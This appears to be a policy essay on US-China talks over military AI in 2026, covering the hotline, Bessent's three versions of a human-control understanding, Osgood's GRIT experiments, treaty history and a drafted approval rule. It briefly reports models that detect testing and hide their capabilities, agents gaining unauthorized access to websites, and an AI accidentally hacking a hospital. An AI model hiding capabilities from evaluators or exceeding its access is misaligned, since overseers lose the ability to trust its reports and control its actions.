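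The commerce ministry's statement also placed the dialogue within the existing trade consultations, which Bessent and the vice-premier He Lifeng lead. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that the September session took place during the eighth round of those consultations. This arrangement has an advantage because the two teams meet often and their leaders can reach both presidents. It also makes it easier to trade a concession on AI safety for one on soybeans or chips. However, neither Bessent nor He commands military forces, which is a difficulty for an agreement about military decisions.

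The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an important path towards global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments can still meet despite these different aims, at least until one of them proposes taking the results to the UN.

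### What the channel could do

Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline was the most likely outcome. He thought its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

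Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two sides to focus the channel on the most harmful incidents, such as an AI system accidentally hacking a hospital and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that no government would use the channel to announce its own attack, but one might urgently want to explain that what looked like an attack was an accident in AI research.

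But an attacker would say the same. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington would want Beijing to believe the apology whether or not it was true. Aumann's objection therefore applies to hotline messages as well as summit statements. An apology sent before the victim has noticed the break-in is more credible, because an attacker who sent one would expose its own operation.

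A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Paul Triolo thinks the new channel could remain useful in periods of tension if the two governments find a way to protect sensitive information. A line staffed by engineers might be easier to keep open than one between ministers, because answering it would carry less political meaning.

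In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described more ambitious plans. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

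The meeting in Shenzhen took place nine days later. VOA confirmed that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding on military decisions, so its content depends on Bessent's interview with CNBC. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes enough of the interview to show that Bessent gave three versions of the understanding: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

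The versions permit different things. Both navies have ships with guns that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor's approval. The first version would forbid that, even though a sailor approving each shot might be too late. The second probably allows it, because shooting down one missile is not a major action. The third restricts only the launch of an operation, so a commander who approved an invasion could leave every later decision to software.

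Even the strictest version, read loosely, requires little of either country. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials decide what is appropriate. At UN talks in 2018, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that, among other features, run without any human intervention and cannot be switched off, so a weapon with an off switch would not count as unacceptable. On these definitions, both governments could affirm human involvement without changing anything, which makes the understanding shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

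The Chinese account contains only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) puts Xinhua's version of that call beside Bessent's words without noting the difference, although its headline follows Bessent. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* does note that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

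This omission is more telling because of what happened in 2024. After Lima, the Chinese summary repeated the nuclear sentence, so Beijing has been willing to confirm such an understanding when it thinks it has made one. Xi may have stated his usual principle and Trump agreed, with Bessent then giving it a military meaning that both men would accept but neither had spelled out. Or the two may have discussed weapons and the Chinese side preferred not to publicize it. The Epoch Times, which published Frudd's report, asked the White House about the agreement and got no answer. In the remarks that Frudd quotes, Trump talked about joint guardrails and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", not about military decisions.

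The understanding could hardly have reassured anyone watching what the two governments did that month. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. On 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Pete Hegseth announced that the United States would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use more AI and drones. Chinese generals would probably prepare for the possibility that the command won't keep humans in charge, even though it can.

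Americans have similar reasons to worry about China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

### The November dialogue and the December accusations

The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, said both sides had confirmed the date and that the preparations were again part of the trade consultations. Public reporting up to early December does not make clear whether the meeting took place that day or produced anything. Even a successful first exchange might have stayed private, since Sisson and others had hoped mainly for a discussion of recent incidents and safety practices.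 But the meeting was one of the few promises in the September texts that an outsider could check, and a government that wanted credit for holding it would normally announce it.

By 1 December 2026 the two governments were quarrelling in public. American agencies had warned companies about the risks of new Chinese regulations, and China's commerce ministry replied by listing American measures taken since Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. According to United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險* (2026), the list included the limits on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad, which the ministry described as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. It also included Treasury sanctions against a Chinese AI start-up and its investors over alleged theft of trade secrets, the subject of the 2015 promise. The ministry said the American measures departed from the important consensus between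 the two leaders.

That consensus is vague. In May Trump and Xi endorsed a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argued from the start that they defined it differently. American officials have traditionally used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side is tempted to use its nuclear weapons first. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, gave it a much wider meaning on 13 November, when he asked the two countries to turn the consensus into concrete policies. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation on AI and technology, and for an end to treating such subjects as matters of security. The chip rule announced three days later broke the agreement under Wang's definition but was unrelated to it under the American one.

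This clearly resembles what happened with the Basic Principles of 1972, though the damage so far is much smaller. China would have objected to the chip rule anyway, as it had objected to American restrictions in Geneva in 2024, but the consensus let it also accuse the United States of bad faith. China based that accusation on the general statement from May, not on the sentence about military decisions. Neither side has publicly accused the other of breaking that sentence, and it would be difficult to do so because "major" is undefined and both armed forces are free to interpret "involved".

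### A floor, or no change?

The more hopeful analysts do not claim that the two countries have achieved much. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks. Sisson expected no breakthroughs but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

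Their best argument is that the principle of human control survived a change of president. Trump had no obligation to keep the nuclear understanding he inherited from Biden, yet by Bessent's account he accepted the same principle for a much wider range of operations. An American officer who thinks a planned system leaves people too little control can now cite the president as well as a directive.

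Bessent's own words can be read as evidence that nothing has changed. Asked how the United States could cooperate with China on military AI and still win the race, he said that the two matters were very different and that "we must stay ahead". Centrum.cz concluded that nobody could yet judge whether the understanding would change anything. Liao agrees with the principle but expects fatal AI mistakes to keep happening until a catastrophe forces everyone to reconsider.

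I find the first view more convincing for the dialogue and the channel, which at least require officials to do something. I find the second more convincing for the Shenzhen understanding, because a shared minimum is useful only if both parties know what it is, and Bessent described three different ones in a single interview.

There is little evidence of changed beliefs. The clearest sign on the American side is an unnamed official's comment to the Los Angeles Times in September that Xi's call for human control reflected growing concern within China over whether either government could contain the technology. If other Americans had assumed that Beijing cared only about winning, they could learn of this concern from a summit. But the official may have learned of it from intelligence reports or Chinese publications and merely recognized it in Xi's speech.

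Trump's public position also changed. In September he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, but after Shenzhen he said that both he and Xi wanted moderate regulation. He may have concluded that China would accept limits too, as cooperation in an assurance game requires. But he had other reasons to change his language, because in the meantime he had signed an accord with American companies and faced growing pressure at home over AI accidents. He also told reporters on his return that "whoever wins SI wins", which suggests he still expected China to press any advantage.

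China cancelled maritime talks in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. But in November 2026 it went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after a chip rule aimed directly at its AI industry. That might be a hopeful sign of some confidence in the relationship, although Xi was hosting leaders from across the Asia-Pacific that week and would have embarrassed himself by turning one of them away.

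Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires. If the Chinese summary of that meeting mentions military decisions, Bessent's account of Shenzhen will become much easier to believe.

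## What has to accompany the words

People who have studied failed declarations usually recommend adding something to the next one. Their proposals come down to six:

- definitions of the important terms
- a first act that the rival can observe
- a cost that an insincere party would not pay
- a standing body to settle disputes over meaning
- an open record of what the parties still dispute
- support at home that will outlast the people who signed

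Rivals have managed without each of these at least once, so none is strictly necessary. The exceptions help show when rivals can do without one.

### Definitions and open disagreements

The water treaty between Israel and Jordan is good evidence that agreements need defined terms. The two countries mostly delivered the volumes that the annex specified, but quarrelled over the extra water whose source it left open. The agreement on incidents at sea is evidence against this, because it worked even though the Soviet and American navies never fixed a distance for "well clear". But naval officers already had a common practice. There is no common practice yet for supervising military AI, so vague wording is riskier there.

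The best argument for writing disagreements down is the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, rejected an American draft full of the usual agreeable phrases, and the two governments instead set out their opposing views on Vietnam, Korea and Taiwan in separate passages. Neither could later claim that the other had misled it about Taiwan, and they established diplomatic relations in 1979 with that dispute unresolved. Both also feared the Soviet Union, which gave them a strong reason to get along.

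Candour can also prevent an agreement. If the water treaty had recorded that Israel denied Jordan any right to the Sea of Galilee, Jordan's government would have found it very hard to defend the treaty at home. Publishing a disagreement also does not resolve it. McCloy and Zorin published theirs in 1961, but general disarmament still stalled over it.

### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, a way for one side to begin reducing tension without waiting for an agreement. As a Macmillan psychology textbook describes it, a government first announces that the two sides share interests and that it intends to reduce tension. It then takes one or more small conciliatory steps without weakening its ability to retaliate.

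Osgood attached rules to these steps. The government should announce each one beforehand and carry it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. It should choose steps that the rival can check, and invite a response without dictating it. If the rival doesn't respond, the government should keep taking steps for a while. If the rival reciprocates, the government can take larger steps. If the rival tries to exploit the government's restraint, the government should retaliate in proportion and then resume the steps.

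GRIT combines a statement of shared principles with acts, because each is easy to dismiss alone. A suspicious government can explain away an unannounced troop withdrawal as a budget cut, and an announcement without a withdrawal as propaganda. Osgood hoped that a series of announcements, each followed by the promised act, would leave it with fewer excuses. But the first few steps are small enough that a government planning a betrayal could take them too.

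### Lindskold's experiments

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, and his colleagues tested the programme for about a decade. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had programmed.

In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against one of four opponents. The GRIT opponent declared a general intention to cooperate, announced specific moves and sometimes retaliated when a participant exploited it. Another made deceitful announcements, a third played tit-for-tat without announcements, and the last cooperated half the time. GRIT drew the most cooperation and worked as well on groups as on individuals, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use it on companies or governments.

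However, GRIT's lead disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing anything. Consistent good behaviour had become as effective as good behaviour that came with an announcement, as it did in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust experiment.

The advantage lasted longer in Lindskold (1979), *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*. Its 96 participants chose before, after or at the same time as the opponent. Those who chose after the opponent could most easily exploit the opponent's cooperation, much as a company can exploit a competitor that has already delayed a model. They still cooperated more with a GRIT opponent than with one that had cooperated only half the time. The difference persisted through the last ten rounds, when the opponent no longer punished exploitation.

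The wording of a promise also made a difference. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, gave some of their 48 participants a handwritten note from the opponent after ten rounds. In one version, the opponent promised to cooperate if the participant did. In the other, the opponent promised unconditionally to cooperate and added that both players had to do so to get the most points. Both notes helped, but the unconditional one helped more, particularly once the opponent was cooperating every time. Only the unconditional note gave a reason, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. OpenAI's policy that it may relax its safeguards if a competitor does is closer to the conditional note.

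Announced conciliation increased cooperation even after a hostile start in two studies with 200 participants, reported in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986). This held whether the opponent had begun by refusing to cooperate, ignoring what the participant did, or using threats and insults. In one of the studies, the opponent then went back to competing without saying so, and the participants became highly competitive again.

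Earlier retaliation may even help if it is proportionate. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women threatened an opponent with a ten-point penalty for not cooperating. When the women imposed it, the opponent took zero, five, ten or twenty points from them in return, and afterwards sent a series of honest promises. In the first rounds after the promises began, women who had lost ten points cooperated more than those who had lost five or twenty.

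These experiments show how people respond to a sincere conciliatory programme, because the experimenters scripted one side to do what it promised. They can't show how to recognize an insincere one, and the participants had only points or small sums to lose. Research on real governments reached similar conclusions, however. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed studies of states as well as laboratory games, and both supported general reciprocity, with occasional one-sided gestures to break out of mutual hostility.

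### From American University to the test ban

Supporters of GRIT often cite the summer of 1963. On 10 June, Kennedy said at American University in Washington that Americans should re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. On 20 June the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. By the end of October Kennedy had approved sales of wheat to the Soviet Union, and the UN had adopted its resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit.

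The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article. He argued that each side had answered the other's gestures and that tension had fallen as a result, though he thought their effect was mainly psychological. The gestures certainly required little sacrifice, since the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and had no urgent need for another.

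The timing also supports Osgood less than it seems to. Khrushchev had agreed to receive the negotiators before Kennedy spoke. The United States and Britain had offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August 1962, so Khrushchev accepted terms that were already available. Since that offer, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and the Soviet quarrel with China had become so bad that talks between the two Communist parties failed in Moscow in July 1963. Kennedy's speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to defend an agreement he already had good reasons to want, but this one case isn't enough to separate the speech's effect from the other causes.

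Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium shows that even a visible sacrifice may not persuade a rival to reciprocate. In August 1985 he stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to join him. In 1986 he let American scientists set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda, because the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests. The Americans wanted to go on testing whatever Gorbachev did, and they continued throughout the moratorium, which the Soviet Union ended after eighteen months.

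In December 1988 Gorbachev went further, announcing that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, so an insincere one would probably not have given them up. Two years later the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed their treaty on conventional forces. Communist rule had collapsed across Eastern Europe by then, so the withdrawal was only part of the reason.

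Rivals don't always need to make a sacrifice to back up a statement of principles. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by accepting the 1963 declaration on outer space, and the treaty that followed is still in force. A sacrifice matters more when each side suspects that the other wants something it could get by cheating.

### Somewhere to argue, and support at home

The annual naval reviews are the best evidence for a standing body. The Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to handle questions about their missile treaties, had a more mixed record. It could settle misunderstandings, but it could not make a government admit a violation. Its members met in private and resolved several technical complaints in the 1970s. In 1983, the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia,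 where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials maintained for years that it was for tracking objects in space, until the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty.

Formal ratification does not by itself determine whether a promise survives a change of leader. The Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19 in September 1963, after Kennedy had assured the Joint Chiefs of Staff that underground testing would continue, and his successors kept to the ban. The Senate also approved the ABM Treaty, by 88 votes to 2, but George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. It never approved the 1979 treaty on strategic weapons, yet Reagan, who had called that treaty fatally flawed, broadly respected its limits until 1986 because he preferred them to having none.

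Ratification therefore seems to matter less than whether later leaders still find the promise useful. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI lacks even modest legal support in the United States. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Frudd reported in November that Congress had not passed them.

### What the 2023 workshop proposed

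The 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and Berkeley considered practical measures that rivals could use to reduce the risks of AI. A government could use a hotline, for example, to explain whether a person or a machine was responsible for a dangerous act. But Shoker and colleagues think a hotline may work only if both sides already agree about the risks and believe that such measures reduce them. This is one of the better arguments for shared principles, because a general who thinks software errors are rare is unlikely to believe a rival who apologizes for one.

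Researchers have offered different explanations for why China's military refused an American call during the balloon crisis of February 2023. Some thought Chinese commanders saw such contacts as a disadvantage because they made brazen behaviour seem normal. Another thought no officer wanted to take the blame for a mistake or report bad news to superiors. Installing more phone lines would not solve either problem.

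The participants discussed incident notices but could not agree on what counts as an incident. It might be the discovery of a new ability, such as designing a toxin, or the large-scale misuse of a known one. They suggested that a trusted third party could collect reports and remove identifying details, much as national computer emergency teams handle reports of hacking.

They also recommended system cards, documents that describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Outsiders can read one without access to the model, but they cannot easily confirm what it says, and a military rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe a newer difficulty, that some models can tell when someone is testing them and may hide what they can do. Even a card written honestly can therefore be wrong.

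Companies have gone further than governments in adopting these ideas. The leading American developers routinely publish system cards for major models, though not for classified military versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats.

The main result between the United States and China is the incident channel promised in September 2026. Paul Triolo told VOA that it would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Both countries have some of the domestic reporting rules he considers necessary. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A California law passed that year requires large AI developers to report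 critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but neither rule requires anyone to notify the other country.

### What rivals can share, check and leave

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared safety protocols is the most suitable for cooperation. For example, American and Chinese engineers could design a tamper-proof seal for a rack of chips without teaching each other to train a better model. A test for a model's knowledge of biological weapons would be harder to share, because a good one contains some of that knowledge.

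Full verification would be far more intrusive than a seal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

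Arithmetic shows why they set that limit so low. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their methods also check how developers train models but not how armies use them, so counting chips cannot reveal whether an officer approved a strike.

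Governments will also want to know how they can leave an agreement. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified what conditions would end the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a single state could withdraw. For a limit on AI training, he recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out when development can safely resume. A signatory could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

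He based the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the centre was finished. A short notice period makes governments more willing to sign, but it reassures them less, because each knows the other's restraint could end within months. A fixed expiry date has a similar drawback, since developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the period preparing to race.

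### Redrafting one sentence

According to Rediff, Bessent said in November that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Humans were involved when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In Shoker and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew acted on that reading even though the system later corrected it. The commander of a nearby American ship had worked out that the aircraft was civilian, but trusted Aegis over his own judgement and did not speak up.

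A useful promise would have to specify what the human does. American and Chinese forces often meet at sea and in the air, so the two governments could start there. They might agree on the following (the wording and figures are invented):

1. Neither country's forces will fire on a crewed ship or aircraft of the other on an AI system's recommendation until an officer has approved that target. Defence against incoming missiles is exempt.
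2. The officer must have the authority to refuse, see the sensor data as well as the recommendation, and have at least 30 seconds to consider them.
3. Each command will log the recommendation, the data shown and the officer's decision. At noon every day, each country will send the other a digital fingerprint of its logs.
4. If a weapon fires without the required approval, the country responsible will report it through the incident channel within two hours, even if the shot misses.
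5. The daily exchange will begin on 1 June 2027, and officers from both countries will review the procedure that month and every year afterwards.

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one entry in the file changes the code, but nobody can read the file from the code. If two governments sent each other the codes for their logs, either could produce its log after an incident, and the other could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Sending the code at the same time every day, whatever happened, would keep a government from revealing how busy its forces are.

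| Addition | What it settles | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Which shots need approval | Drones may not attack crewed ships on their own, and the exemption reveals that missile defences may fire automatically |
| The human's role | Whether a quick tap on a screen is enough | A delay that the rival can plan around |
| The record | What the officer saw and decided | Producing a log after an incident reveals what the sensors can detect |
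| The notice | Whether the government says the shot was unauthorized | Admitting a fault that an enemy might exploit, before investigators understand it |
| The first date | When others can call the promise broken | Units that cannot keep logs by then must stop using AI recommendations for these attacks |

The 30 seconds would probably be the hardest term to accept. A jet flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in that time. Commanders would ask for a general exemption for self-defence. But the captain of the *Vincennes* thought he was defending his ship, so the exemption would remove the protection where it was most needed. Kitsch Liao, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Officers from both countries could play through a few such encounters before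 their governments settled on a number.

The fingerprints prove only that nobody altered a log later. A government could still write a false log or leave a secret weapon out of the system. To make cheating harder, each side could choose two days a year and ask to see the other's logs from an exercise held on those days. Both sides would have to reveal more, but a government that had already let software take over the decision would have to forge a whole exercise.

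The draft leaves out uncrewed vessels, attacks on land and the decision to go to war, and the governments could say openly that they had not agreed on those. The officers who already meet under the maritime agreement of 1998 could handle disputes about the wording. Each government could also write the approval rule into its own military regulations, so that a new president or commander would have to repeal it instead of forgetting it.
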